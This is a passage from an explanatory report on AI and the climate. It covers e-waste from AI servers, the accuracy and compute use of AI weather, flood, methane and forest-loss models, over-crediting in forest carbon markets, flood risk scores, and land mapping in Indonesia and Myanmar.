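Poorer producers have also introduced controls. Congo's limits on cobalt exports helped to raise the price by around 130 per cent between January 2025 and April 2026. Zimbabwe has restricted trade in lithium and Mozambique in graphite. Such measures can give a mining country a larger share of the value, although it may sell less and miners may lose work. The larger prize is refining. The IEA estimates that Latin America could earn nearly 50 per cent more from its minerals if it processed most of them itself, but that requires cheap finance, reliable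 power and technology that many of its countries lack. (Investors are also funding AI tools that search for new ore deposits, which could weaken the position of existing producers.)

### Electronic waste and replacement cycles

The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, according to the UN's *Global E-waste Monitor*, and less than a quarter of it is known to have been properly recycled. Old circuit boards can contain lead, cadmium and mercury. Where people burn cables or use acid to recover the valuable metals, they and their neighbours can breathe in the toxic ones or drink them in their water.

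In a 2024 study in *Nature Computational Science*, Peng Wang and colleagues estimated that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. The upper figure averages about 450,000 tonnes a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's electronic waste in 2022. They found that measures such as using equipment for longer and reusing parts could reduce the total by 16 to 86 per cent.

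The amount of electronic waste depends heavily on how often companies replace their servers. Suppose the hypothetical site with 100 megawatts of computing load has 10,000 AI servers, each of which draws 10 kilowatts and weighs 130 kilograms. If its owner replaces them every three years, the site discards an average of about 430 tonnes a year, compared with about 220 if the owner replaces them every six years. Most of the servers bought in 2026 won't become waste until around 2030, and some will be resold to buyers who need less computing power.

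Keeping a server longer reduces waste but can increase emissions, because newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour. Using location-based accounting, Schneider and colleagues report operational emissions of 793 grams per quintillion calculations for the TPU v5e and 316 for the newer v6e, which also has 38 grams of embodied emissions. Replacing the old chip would therefore cut emissions from 793 grams to 354. These figures assume Google's average electricity, at 366 grams per kilowatt-hour. On a grid like Quebec's, at 20 grams, the old chip would cause about 43 grams and the new one about 55, so keeping the old chip would be better. The two are equal at around 29 grams per kilowatt-hour. Most grids are dirtier than that, so early replacement often helps the climate if the new chips only do the old chips' work, but it increases demand for metals whether or not emissions fall.

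### Which stages researchers have neglected

Huang and colleagues reviewed 12,825 studies of water or energy use in mining, chipmaking, data centres and electronic-waste processing. Data centres dominate the energy research, and about 71 per cent of the energy studies on them measured direct energy use. Chip factories receive much less attention, even though they use large amounts of electricity and water.

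The review found even fewer attempts to connect the stages. None of the 856 studies of water and data centres measured a link with mining, chipmaking or waste. Social effects appeared in about 1 per cent of the water studies and 1.6 per cent of the energy studies. Only two studies of energy use in mining covered social effects in distant places.

Huang and colleagues ran their language models only on titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some results in the full texts. Most of the mining and chipmaking studies weren't about AI. The review drew on academic journals, so it probably left out much of the best evidence on places like Rubaya, which comes from UN investigators and reporters.

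## How AI is used to observe and predict the climate

Most climate AI is very different from a chatbot. In *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) collected 8,504 papers from 2020 to 2024 that apply AI to research on subjects such as fresh water, oceans and disasters. They could classify the methods in 5,603 of them. Of these, about 42 per cent used classical machine learning, such as random forests, which combine the results of many simple decision trees. Another 39 per cent used deep learning for a single task, which means training a neural network (a program that passes data through many layers of simple calculations) to do one job, such as mapping coral reefs. Only 19 per cent used the newer generation of AI, which includes language models and image generators.

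These figures are approximate because a small language model classified the papers from their abstracts, and its classifications agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 88 per cent of the time. The review counts research papers, not services in daily use. Google DeepMind paid for part of the work and employs two of the authors, but it does not obviously benefit from the finding that older methods are still the most common.

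### Two ways to forecast the weather

The older way to forecast the weather is to solve physical equations. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, first combines readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with its previous forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid. Forecasters call this estimate an analysis. A supercomputer then uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how air and moisture will move over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until the forecast reaches 15 days ahead. Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so ECMWF runs the model about 50 times from slightly different starting points. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, shows how likely each outcome is.

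An AI weather model learns patterns from past weather, usually from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction that a physics-based model produces from old observations. In a typical design, the AI model receives the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Training brings these predictions close to the reanalysis. To make a real forecast, the model starts from the latest analysis and then uses its own output as the next input, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

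ECMWF trained its own AI model, AIFS, first on a reanalysis of 1979 to 2018 and then on the centre's operational analyses, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon. AIFS therefore depends on the physics-based model for its training data and its starting point. When ECMWF prepared a major upgrade of the physics-based model for 2026, the new analyses increased AIFS's temperature errors by up to 20 per cent in tests. Clare, Hahner and colleagues describe in *Implementation of AIFS v2* how they trained AIFS further on the new analyses to fix this.

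Google's latest model relies less on analyses, though it still needs one from ECMWF to start from. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *WeatherNext 3* that the newest available analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old. Their model also takes in satellite images only about an hour old, so it can produce a new forecast every hour. It learns from weather-station readings too.

### How accurate the weather forecasts are

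Forecasters often score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average distance between forecasts and outcome − ½ × average distance between forecasts

If an ensemble of two forecasts predicts 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 21, the forecasts miss by 2 degrees on average. The average distance between forecasts is also 2 degrees (counting each forecast's zero distance from itself). Subtracting half of that distance from the average miss gives a score of 1 degree, and lower scores are better. Because of this subtraction, an ensemble with a realistic spread scores better than one whose forecasts cluster tightly around a wrong value.

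Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. Its rain forecasts are about 10 per cent better, which gives between half a day and a day of extra notice. ECMWF put an upgraded version of AIFS into service on 12 May 2026. Rasp and colleagues compared Google's WeatherNext 3 with that version over six weeks in July and August. WeatherNext 3's errors were about 10 per cent smaller, on average, for conditions above the surface in the first week of the forecast. Google ran this test itself, and six weeks of one summer is a small sample.

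The measured accuracy of a rain forecast depends heavily on the data used to check it. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) advertises improvements of up to 60 per cent against a NASA satellite product, 30 per cent against American radar and 10 per cent against rain gauges. Google trained the model partly on the NASA product, so the 60 per cent figure isn't an independent test. The rain gauges are independent, so the 10 per cent figure is probably the better guide to the improvement a farmer would notice.

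Physics-based models still outperform AI models in some comparisons. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that, of ECMWF's two ensembles, the uncorrected physics-based one predicted wind speed 10 metres above the ground substantially better at every forecast range. ECMWF's advisory committee had concluded that the AI system, AIFS, predicted the same quantity better, especially over Europe and flat terrain. Both findings concern versions from before the May upgrade, and they suggest that which system is more accurate depends on the location and the data used to check the forecasts.

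AI's most impressive results are in predicting the paths of hurricanes. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's cyclone model, tested on storms from 2023 and 2024, was as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in real use, by early September 2026, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' positions were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. In October it predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Google's model was only about as accurate as the Hurricane Center at predicting storms' strength. Its forecasts can also jump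 from one run to the next. Human forecasters change theirs gradually, at some loss of accuracy, because officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations.

### Flood warnings on rivers without gauges

Most of the world's rivers have no gauge. Google's 2023 study, which *Nature* published in 2024, tested how well the approach behind Flood Hub works on them. The model predicts a river's flow for each of the next seven days from recent weather, a weather forecast, and fixed facts about the land that drains into the river, such as area, slope and soil. It is a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that carries information forward from day to day, so it can represent slow changes such as soil filling with water before a flood.

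The researchers used records from 5,680 gauges. They trained the model on some gauges and tested it on others whose records it had never received, to simulate rivers without gauges. They counted a flood as correctly predicted if the forecast and the real flow crossed the same danger threshold within two days of each other. They then measured recall, the share of real floods that the model predicted, and precision, the share of predicted floods that happened. If ten floods occur and a system issues eight warnings, six of them correct, its recall is 60 per cent and its precision 75 per cent.

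Google's five-day flood forecasts were about as reliable as same-day forecasts from GloFAS, the European public flood-awareness system. Its forecasts in Africa were about as reliable as those from GloFAS in Europe. These are large gains, but over a system that missed many floods, and reliability fell for rarer and larger ones. The study also allows a generous two-day error in timing, so a flood predicted for Thursday that arrives on Tuesday counts as a success, even though a family that planned to leave on Wednesday would still be at home. The test covers only river flow, not errors in Google's separate flood maps.

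### Tracking emissions from space

Methane is the easiest greenhouse gas to trace to its source from orbit. It absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light, so a satellite can measure how much of it lies between the ground and space. A neural network then searches the resulting images for plumes, the long streaks that form downwind of a leak. Finally, analysts estimate how fast the gas is escaping:

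emission rate = wind speed × extra methane in the plume ÷ length of the plume

If a plume 2 kilometres long contains an extra tonne of methane and the wind blows at 10.8 kilometres per hour, the source emits about 5.4 tonnes an hour. Few leaks have a wind gauge nearby, and a 30 per cent error in the wind speed causes a 30 per cent error in the emissions estimate.

Berend Schuit and colleagues at SRON, the Dutch space research institute, applied this approach to a European satellite's images from 2021 and found 2,974 plumes, averaging 44 tonnes an hour. Each pixel covers several kilometres, so the satellite detects only very large sources, and its images often don't show which of several neighbouring facilities is responsible.

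The best way to test satellite detection of methane is to release a known amount of the gas and see who finds it. Evan Sherwin and colleagues at Stanford did this in the Arizona desert, releasing between 0.2 and 7.2 tonnes an hour. Five teams analysed the satellite data without knowing the amounts. They detected 71 per cent of the releases, and three-quarters of their estimates were within 50 per cent of the true rate. Performance over forests, snow or water is probably worse, because plumes are easier to see over dry, bright ground. The trial tested satellites and analysts together, so it doesn't show how much AI adds. AI's main advantage is speed, since people can't examine every image of the planet every day.

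Carbon dioxide from a single power station is harder to detect because the air already contains so much of the gas. Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes emissions estimates for individual facilities, therefore relies on indirect signs. For some power plants, its models estimate electricity production from the visible steam from cooling towers, and the coalition then converts electricity to emissions. It trains the models on data from countries where plants report their output. Many other countries publish no such records, so the models' errors there are largely unknown. When the coalition has no usable images of a plant, it uses averages for similar plants.

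Estimates of emissions can differ widely even where records are good. Kevin Gurney and colleagues at Northern Arizona University compared Climate TRACE's figures for road traffic emissions in 260 American urban areas with their own and found an average difference of about 70 per cent. Gurney's figures are also estimates, but they draw on detailed local traffic data. A city official should be very cautious about using either set to check whether emissions fell by 5 per cent in a year.

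### Detecting forest loss

Programs detect forest loss by comparing satellite images of the same place over time. Matthew Hansen and colleagues at the University of Maryland produced the best-known global map in 2013 from about 650,000 images. People first labelled examples of forest and cleared land. A set of decision trees then learned which changes in reflected light indicate forest loss, and applied those rules to every 30-metre square of land. When the researchers checked a sample by eye, about 13 per cent of the squares marked as loss were wrong, and the map had missed about 12 per cent of the real loss.

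These error rates are more informative than overall accuracy, which was above 99 per cent. Suppose a forest has a million squares and loses 5,000 of them in a year. A program that correctly classifies 99.5 per cent of the standing forest would still raise nearly 5,000 false alarms, so about half its alerts would be wrong even if it found every clearing.

Clouds block ordinary satellite images for months in the wet tropics, so forest clearing can go unseen. Radar passes through clouds, and Johannes Reiche and colleagues at Wageningen University used it to build an alert system for the Congo Basin. For clearings of at least 0.2 hectares, under 3 per cent of alerts were false and the system missed about 5 per cent of the loss. The system uses a fairly simple statistical method, which is another reason not to assume that newer AI is always better.

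Neither system can determine from tree loss alone whether the clearing was illegal, or even whether it was deforestation, because a timber company that harvests and replants a plantation also causes tree loss. Alerts don't stop clearing by themselves, either. Fanny Moffette and colleagues studied 22 tropical countries and found that the probability of deforestation fell by 18 per cent in the parts of Africa where people had subscribed to alerts, with no clear effect on other continents.

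### How much computing these models use

Rasp and colleagues report their computing in unusual detail. Training the two networks that make up WeatherNext 3 took 13.7 chip-years, or about 120,000 chip-hours. Each forecast takes 6.3 minutes on four chips, and an ensemble contains 64 forecasts. If Google runs a full ensemble every hour, about 27 chips are busy all year. The electricity figures below are based on an assumed 1 kilowatt for each AI chip, including its share of the server and cooling, and 10 watts for each ordinary processor core.

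| Task | Computing | Rough electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Global forest map of 2013 | 1 million core-hours | 10 megawatt-hours |
| Training WeatherNext 3 | 120,000 chip-hours | 120 megawatt-hours |
| Running WeatherNext 3 for a year | 235,000 chip-hours | 235 megawatt-hours |
| Training GPT-4 | 57 million chip-hours | 57,000 megawatt-hours |

The hypothetical site with 100 megawatts of computing load uses 96 megawatt-hours every hour, so training WeatherNext 3 would take about as much electricity as the site uses in 75 minutes. Running the model for a year takes about as much as a billion short text prompts to Google's Gemini, at 0.24 watt-hours each. These estimates leave out failed experiments and the satellites and supercomputers that produce the data. Even if they are several times too low, one of the largest weather models uses a tiny fraction of the electricity that a leading language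 model does, and most flood and forest models are smaller still.

AI forecasts also take much less time and energy to produce than physics-based ones. ECMWF (2025) says that its AI ensemble is over ten times faster than its physics-based ensemble and uses about 1,000 times less energy. Part of the energy saving comes from the AI model's coarser grid, which has a spacing of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based model. The computation a physics-based model needs rises roughly with the cube of its resolution, since a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. At 31 kilometres, the physics-based model might use about a fortieth of the energy, and the AI model would then use around 25 times less energy than it.

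ECMWF still runs its older system alongside the AI model, so the AI model has not eliminated the older one's energy use. Forecasters also make more forecasts because each one takes less computing. Google produced 50 scenarios for each cyclone in 2025 and now produces 1,000. This seems a good use of a few chips, since the extra scenarios help to show rare but dangerous outcomes.

### Extremes, a warmer climate and missing data

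AI models are weakest on some of the events that matter most. Suppose a storm with 60-knot winds is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A model trained to minimise the average squared error does best by predicting 30 knots at both, which gives an error of 900. Predicting 60 knots at one town and none at the other gives an error of zero half the time and 3,600 the other half, or 1,800 on average. The model therefore learns to predict a weak, blurred storm that will never occur. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* confirms that such smoothing improves global accuracy scores but leads to underestimates of extremes. Ensemble training reduces the problem but does not remove it.

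In 2025, AIFS's forecasts of cyclones' maximum winds were almost 29 knots too low on average. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report an error of around 70 knots for storms that strengthened rapidly. Hurricane strength begins at 64 knots, so a forecast with that error can miss a hurricane. They trained a small second model to correct AIFS's mistakes, which cut the average bias to 2 knots and the error for rapidly strengthening storms to 23 knots. They attribute part of the problem to AIFS's coarse grid. But Google's cyclone model has a similar grid and predicts intensity well. It was trained on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on reanalysis, so training data is probably at least as important as the grid.

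Published scores can also leave out extremes. Rasp and colleagues scored rain by intensity only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, because heavier rain was too rare for reliable results. That is moderate rain, and most people who need a flood warning are worried about much heavier rain.

Climate change makes the problem worse, because it produces weather with no precedent in the training data. Patterns learned from past weather may not hold in a hotter atmosphere, although the laws of physics still do. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by removing all Category 3 to 5 hurricanes from an AI model's training data. The model then forecast Category 5 storms as much weaker than they were. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So an AI model can forecast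 a heatwave unlike any France has had if Spain has had a similar one, but perhaps not if no place has. For projections decades ahead, scientists still rely mainly on physics-based models, and some use AI to speed up parts of them, such as the cloud calculations.

Errors caused by missing data are spread more unequally across regions. WeatherNext 3 learned from about 5,000 airport weather stations and roughly 15,000 others, which are mostly in Europe and North America. Its developers found strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They reduced these biases by adding artificial stations at random locations, with values taken from ECMWF's analyses and reanalysis. This was sensible, but in the Andes the model therefore largely reproduces physics-based estimates, which it improves on where it has real station data.

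Nobody knows exactly how large the remaining errors are. The developers tested the model on 5 per cent of stations, which they had kept out of training. Because they chose these stations at random, most of them are in well-measured countries, like the training stations. In its launch statement, Google says the model brings detailed forecasts to billions of people in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The model does produce a temperature for every 5-kilometre square there, but those temperatures could still be wrong.

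Flood models have the same weakness, because richer countries publish far more river records. Research is also spread unevenly across countries. In the review by Galaz and colleagues, the United States appears 2,548 times as the country studied or the country where an author is based, while the Maldives appears twice and Niger and Tuvalu do not appear at all.

Inequality in forecast accuracy is older than AI. Manuel Linsenmeier and Jeffrey Shrader found that a seven-day forecast in a rich country can be more accurate than a one-day forecast in a poor one. Wealth is one cause, but some places also have more changeable weather. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) shows that five-day temperature errors are largest in the continental interiors of the far north, and larger in North America than in Europe. But poor countries generally have fewer instruments,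 and their people have fewer resources to cope when a forecast is wrong. Banks and insurers use some of the same predictions, so an error can be costly even if no storm arrives.

A weather service without a supercomputer can now download Google's smallest open AI weather model and run it on a single chip. To correct the model for local conditions, the service still needs years of readings from its own stations and money to maintain them.

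## How climate predictions steer money and land

A forecast or a satellite map affects people's incomes only after an institution makes a rule for acting on it. For example, a carbon registry issues a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a forest project is supposed to have kept out of the atmosphere, and an aid agency sends cash when a flood forecast passes a threshold. Such a rule can produce bad results even if the model behind it is accurate. The best evidence comes from forest carbon markets.

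### From a satellite image to a carbon credit

A forest carbon project earns money by preventing deforestation. It sells credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide, to companies that use them to offset their own emissions. Most of the credits discussed here come from REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation) projects.

The developer first uses satellite images to map the forest and measure how much of it disappears each year, then estimates how much carbon a hectare holds. Foresters traditionally measure tree trunks in sample plots and convert the measurements to weight. A newer method is to train an AI model on such plots and on laser measurements of tree height, then apply it to satellite images of the whole forest. These models tend to do worst in very dense forest, where the images barely change as the trees get bigger. About half the weight of dry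 wood is carbon, and a tonne of carbon becomes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a hectare with 200 tonnes of dry wood holds enough carbon to form about 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The developer also needs a baseline, a prediction of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. Under the older rules, developers chose a "reference area" that was supposed to resemble the project, measured past deforestation there and projected it forward. The number of credits then follows from a simple formula:

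credits = (baseline loss − actual loss) × carbon dioxide per hectare

An auditor checks the figures. A registry issues the credits, holding some back as insurance against fires and other losses, and the developer sells the rest. A buyer who uses a credit for a claim such as "carbon neutral" has to retire it, so that nobody can use it again.

Satellites can measure the actual loss, but nobody can measure the baseline, because it describes something that didn't happen.

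### What happens when the baseline is too high

Suppose a project covers 100,000 hectares of the forest just described. The developer predicts that 1,000 hectares a year would disappear without the project, and satellites show that only 200 do. The project earns 367 credits for each of the 800 hectares it appears to have saved, or about 294,000 credits a year. But because the forest is remote, farmers and loggers would have cleared only 300 hectares a year without the project. The project therefore saved 100 hectares, which justifies about 37,000 credits. The other 257,000 credits are for 700 hectares that were never at risk. At 5 dollars each, they bring in about 1.3 million dollars a year, and an airline that buys them can claim to have offset 257,000 tonnes of emissions without having offset any.

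A better carbon map would not solve this problem. If the estimate of 367 tonnes per hectare were a third too high, correcting it would cut the project's credits by a quarter, but the project would still receive eight times as many as it should.

Something similar happened at Kariba, a very large project in Zimbabwe. Verra, the non-profit that runs the largest carbon registry, concluded in 2025 that 15.2 million of the project's 26.8 million credits were excess, because the reference area had lost much less forest than predicted. The ratings company Sylvera says it had noticed the problem in 2021. Its *Verra's Kariba REDD+ Decision and Market Impact Analysis* (2025) puts the overstatement of deforestation at 75 to 90 per cent and of the carbon stock at about 33 per cent. Companies had already used Kariba credits to sell "carbon-neutral" cars, coffee and private-jet flights, according to Trellis'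 *Volkswagen and TotalEnergies face risks over 'limbo' carbon credits* (2025).

Verra's rules required developers to compare their predictions with what happened and deduct any excess from later credits. But Kariba's owner, Carbon Green Investments, withdrew the project in 2024, so there were no later credits. South Pole, which helped bring the credits to market, says that it applied the method correctly and that the withdrawal prevented the correction. It has asked Verra to cancel the 2.5 million Kariba credits it still held.

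Buyers had already retired 10.3 million of the excess credits, and Verra has asked Carbon Green Investments to pay for replacements. In *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting*, Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025) estimate that the replacements would cost about 37 million dollars, more than Verra's net assets. They see little reason to expect Carbon Green Investments to pay, and point out that other developers have the same incentive to sell excess credits and leave.

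### How common over-crediting is

Kariba was extreme in size, but other projects also overstated how much deforestation they had prevented. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 early REDD+ projects, which compared each project with similar unprotected land over the same period instead of relying on a prediction. Most projects worked, with 36 of the 44 having less deforestation than the comparison land. Together, however, the 44 projects claimed to have prevented 10.7 times as much deforestation as the evaluations supported. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 26.5. A few very big projects account for much of the excess, and the ratio falls to about 4 without the nine projects that issued the most credits.

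One of the six evaluations, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covered 52 projects in 12 countries. Eos reports that preserved forest backed only 13.2 per cent of those projects' credits. This agrees with the larger study but doesn't independently confirm it, because the larger study includes this evaluation.

One of the industry's two main objections is that independent researchers disagree with each other, as Verra pointed out in a reply quoted by ClimatePartner. One study found less deforestation or degradation in 33 per cent of 12 Brazilian projects, while another found less deforestation in 92 per cent of the same projects. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single project's score, but it doesn't make the credits as a whole reliable, because the evaluations agree that the projects claimed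 too much.

Swinfield and colleagues refuted the other objection, which is that the global forest maps researchers use miss clearings that the projects' own local maps detect. Inside 36 projects, a global satellite map from the European Union recorded a median deforestation rate of 0.26 per cent a year, whereas the projects had reported 0.17 per cent.

They then tried to work out where the excess came from in the 17 projects with enough data. The choice of reference area accounted for about 57 per cent of it. These areas were easier to reach than the projects and had already lost more forest. Forecasting accounted for about 78 per cent. The two add up to more than 100 per cent because the projects' own maps probably also missed deforestation in the reference areas, which lowered the baseline and offset part of the excess. Better satellite measurement alone would probably have prevented very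 little over-crediting, though these percentages are rough because they come from only 17 projects.

### Whether the new risk maps help

Verra says in *On today's release of new CCQI scores for REDD credits* that its older methods were the best science of their time, but that "their time has passed". Under its new method, VM0048, independent data companies map the risk of deforestation across a whole state or country. They estimate the region's total expected forest loss and assign each project a share based on factors such as distance to roads and past clearing. Developers no longer choose a reference area.

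Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary by a ratings firm, estimates that 15 established Brazilian projects would have about 40 per cent fewer credits to sell on average under VM0048, and some over 90 per cent fewer. Most of the improvement probably comes from no longer letting people who profit from a high baseline set it. A developer using a sophisticated AI model could still have produced high baselines.

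Developers still choose the figure for carbon per hectare and monitor deforestation in their own projects. Some have avoided the new maps for now by requesting verification early. Calyx Global expects only three of the five projects seeking verification in Peru to use the maps, and probably none of the four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia.

The new baselines still rely on past deforestation. An expert panel approved the method for a quality label, but four of its 26 members dissented, partly because developers may enrol forests where deforestation is about to fall anyway. Verra replied that developers are unlikely to have better data than its own, and that excess credits in one place will cancel out shortfalls elsewhere. Errors cancel out if enrolment is random, but not if a developer can tell from local politics or a new road plan whether deforestation will rise or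 fall. The alternative is to issue credits only after comparing a project with similar land, as Verra (2025) has begun to do for a forestry project in Appalachia.

A more accurate baseline can hurt people who have protected their forest. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines and tight liquidity provides further support* reports that developers complained that early versions of the maps set baselines too low in Indigenous and protected areas, and Verra revised the drafts. The developers wanted more credits, but the problem is real, because a community that has kept loggers out for decades has a low predicted risk of deforestation, so the market pays it very little to continue.

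An offset project with a perfect baseline can still lose its carbon to fire. In *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned*, Badgley (2026) used NASA fire data to show that fires had burned over a quarter of the project, in Borneo, since August. The project has generated more than 33.6 million credits. Satellites are very good at measuring burned area, since anyone can check where a fire has been, but detecting a fire doesn't replace the trees it burned.

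### How flood scores change premiums and relief

A flood-risk score usually combines the chance of a flood, the number of people or buildings in its way, and how badly the flood would affect them. Insurers use the score to set premiums, and aid agencies use it to decide who gets help first.

The American government's flood insurance programme is a well-documented case of risk scores changing prices. It used to set premiums mostly by a building's flood zone and elevation. Since October 2021 it has priced each building separately, using flood models, the distance to water and the cost of rebuilding. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the median premium was $689 a year and would have to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk. The law limits most increases to 18 per cent a year, so the median household would reach the full price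 in about four years. Some owners pay less under the new system, because the old one overcharged many cheaper homes. The models are mostly conventional, but a more detailed AI model would raise the same problem, since a more accurate score can cost a family money.

Forecasts can also bring help sooner. In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh triggered World Food Programme payments of about 53 dollars to each of more than 23,000 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that households that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The main innovation was to agree on the trigger and the money in advance. The forecasts did not come from AI, but an agency could make the same arrangement with an AI forecast.

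Who gets priority also depends on what a score measures. Suppose a flood does 10,000 dollars of damage to a large house and destroys a shack worth 1,000 dollars. A score based on the value of the damage gives the house a score ten times higher, though its owner may be insured and the family in the shack has lost everything. Selvakumar and Tedesco (2026) warn in *How Can AI Address Climate Justice When Women's Voices Are Silenced?* that disaster models could favour property over safe shelters, medicines and lost informal income in this way. Their article is an opinion piece and documents no such case, but the arithmetic makes the risk plausible.

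### Bhanye's argument about climate data

In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the New Colonialism of Climate Data*, Bhanye extends this concern to the whole global South. Bhanye argues that institutions in rich countries design, fund and govern most AI systems for climate adaptation, and that these systems impose standard definitions of risk on people who had no part in choosing them. Bhanye calls this "epistemic colonialism", meaning control over what counts as knowledge, and recommends local AI infrastructure and training, a role for communities in design, and more weight for indigenous and informal knowledge.

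The first of the argument's two claims, that technology companies from the global North lead the field, has good support. Safir and Sharma (2025) also find this in *Problematising AI for Climate Action as a Global Practice*. But control from abroad doesn't by itself make a flood forecast wrong or harmful.

The second claim is that standard scores miss what matters locally. Bhanye and Paradza (2025), in *The Tyranny of Metrics, the Power of Stories and Epistemic Diplomacy*, collect examples from other researchers. Turkana herders in Kenya cope with drought by moving, changing the mix of their herds and relying on mutual help networks. After Cyclone Idai in Mozambique, displacement and recovery depended partly on who had to care for others. Relief allocated using a score that leaves these things out could easily go to the wrong households. The examples show what scores tend to omit, but they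 don't measure how much relief was misdirected because of an AI system. Bhanye and Paradza also acknowledge that "local knowledge" can hide conflicts within a community and that powerful residents can take over consultations.

The two kinds of evidence can be combined. *Integrating social narratives of flood events* (Bharwani, O'Shea and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in Lusaka, Zambia, in which residents of informal settlements added their experiences to flood-risk maps and suggested ways to reduce the danger.

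### One Map in Indonesia and Myanmar

Whoever draws the official map of an area has a similar power over its land. *Territorializing spatial data* (Faxon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) compares two national projects, both called One Map, that tried to combine official land data on one digital platform. Neither relied on AI, but anyone who acts on a satellite alert about a clearing needs a map like this to find out whose land it is on.

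In Indonesia, the state classifies about two-thirds of the country as its forest estate, largely because of surveys from the authoritarian period before 1998. People across the country found they were living on state land and could face eviction. The One Map initiative grew out of preparations for REDD+, for which Norway had promised a billion dollars. Officials discovered that two ministries' estimates of forest area in Papua differed by 15 million hectares.

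Indigenous groups responded with counter-mapping, making their own maps to challenge official ones. Villagers typically walk their boundaries with GPS receivers, mark farms, graves and hunting grounds, and try to agree on the lines with their neighbours. Indonesian activists urged people to "Map your lands before it gets mapped for you". By the end of 2014 the country's main Indigenous alliance had submitted 517 maps covering over 4.8 million hectares, according to World Rainforest Movement's *Out of the grid*.

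Some communities did gain land. In December 2016 the president recognised the customary forests of nine communities, about 13,000 hectares in total, which was tiny compared with the area on the submitted maps. Faxon and colleagues report that land transfers stalled and that local elites captured some of the gains. The government also ignored a court ruling that it must publish its maps of oil palm plantations. By 2021 the government's main aim for One Map was to attract foreign investment.

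Myanmar's project began as part of a land reform after decades of military rule, with eight million Swiss francs from Switzerland. It lacked strong legal backing, and the country had little tradition of counter-mapping. Civil servants were afraid to reveal how poor their data were, and civil society groups didn't trust the government. One map showed that many minority villages lay outside a zone with limited self-government, so their residents could have lost their vote for ethnic representatives. The project's staff declined to help build a "land bank" of state property for investors, because the state had often grabbed such land from its users.

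After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, a map meant to hold officials to account could help soldiers find people. Faxon and colleagues borrow the term "paradox of exposure" for this problem. People may lose their land if they are missing from the map, because nobody recognises their claim, but appearing on it may make them easier to tax, evict or attack.

### When maps protect land, and when they don't

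Code Green Asia's *GeoAI meets Climate Action* describes how communities in Sarawak, Malaysia, have used their own maps as evidence in court against plantation companies. The village of Rumah Nor won such a case in 2001. Sarawak then passed a law restricting who may survey land. In 2005 an appeal court reversed the judgment because it found too little evidence that the villagers had occupied the disputed area, but it upheld the principle that such land rights exist.

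Carbon finance can also make land more attractive to outsiders. *The human rights impacts of Miro Forestry's carbon tree plantation project* (Lang, 2026) summarises interviews in Sierra Leone, where residents reported losing farmland to the plantation. Many said they hadn't known a carbon project existed there. Measuring the plantation's trees more accurately would make its credits more reliable, but it would not return the residents' farmland.

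Measurement has helped most clearly where residents received the data and could act on them. Tara Slough, Jacob Kopas and Johannes Urpelainen studied 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. About half, chosen at random, received smartphone alerts of forest clearing detected by satellite. The programme trained and paid local people to investigate the alerts, and each community decided what to do about intruders. Deforestation was 52 per cent lower than in the other communities in the first year and 21 per cent lower in the second.

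## Whether AI saves more emissions than it causes

Researchers could test the forest alerts in Peru because some villages received them and others didn't. Claims that AI will cut emissions from power plants, factories and cars rarely come with such a comparison. Many also leave out emissions that AI causes.

### From a claimed saving to a net saving

In 2022 Lynn Kaack and colleagues sorted AI's effects on emissions into three levels. Computing-related effects come from making and running the hardware. Application-level effects are the immediate results of using AI, such as a heating system burning less gas or an oil well producing more oil. Systemic effects are slower, indirect changes in how people and institutions behave, for example if people give up the bus for cheap self-driving taxis.

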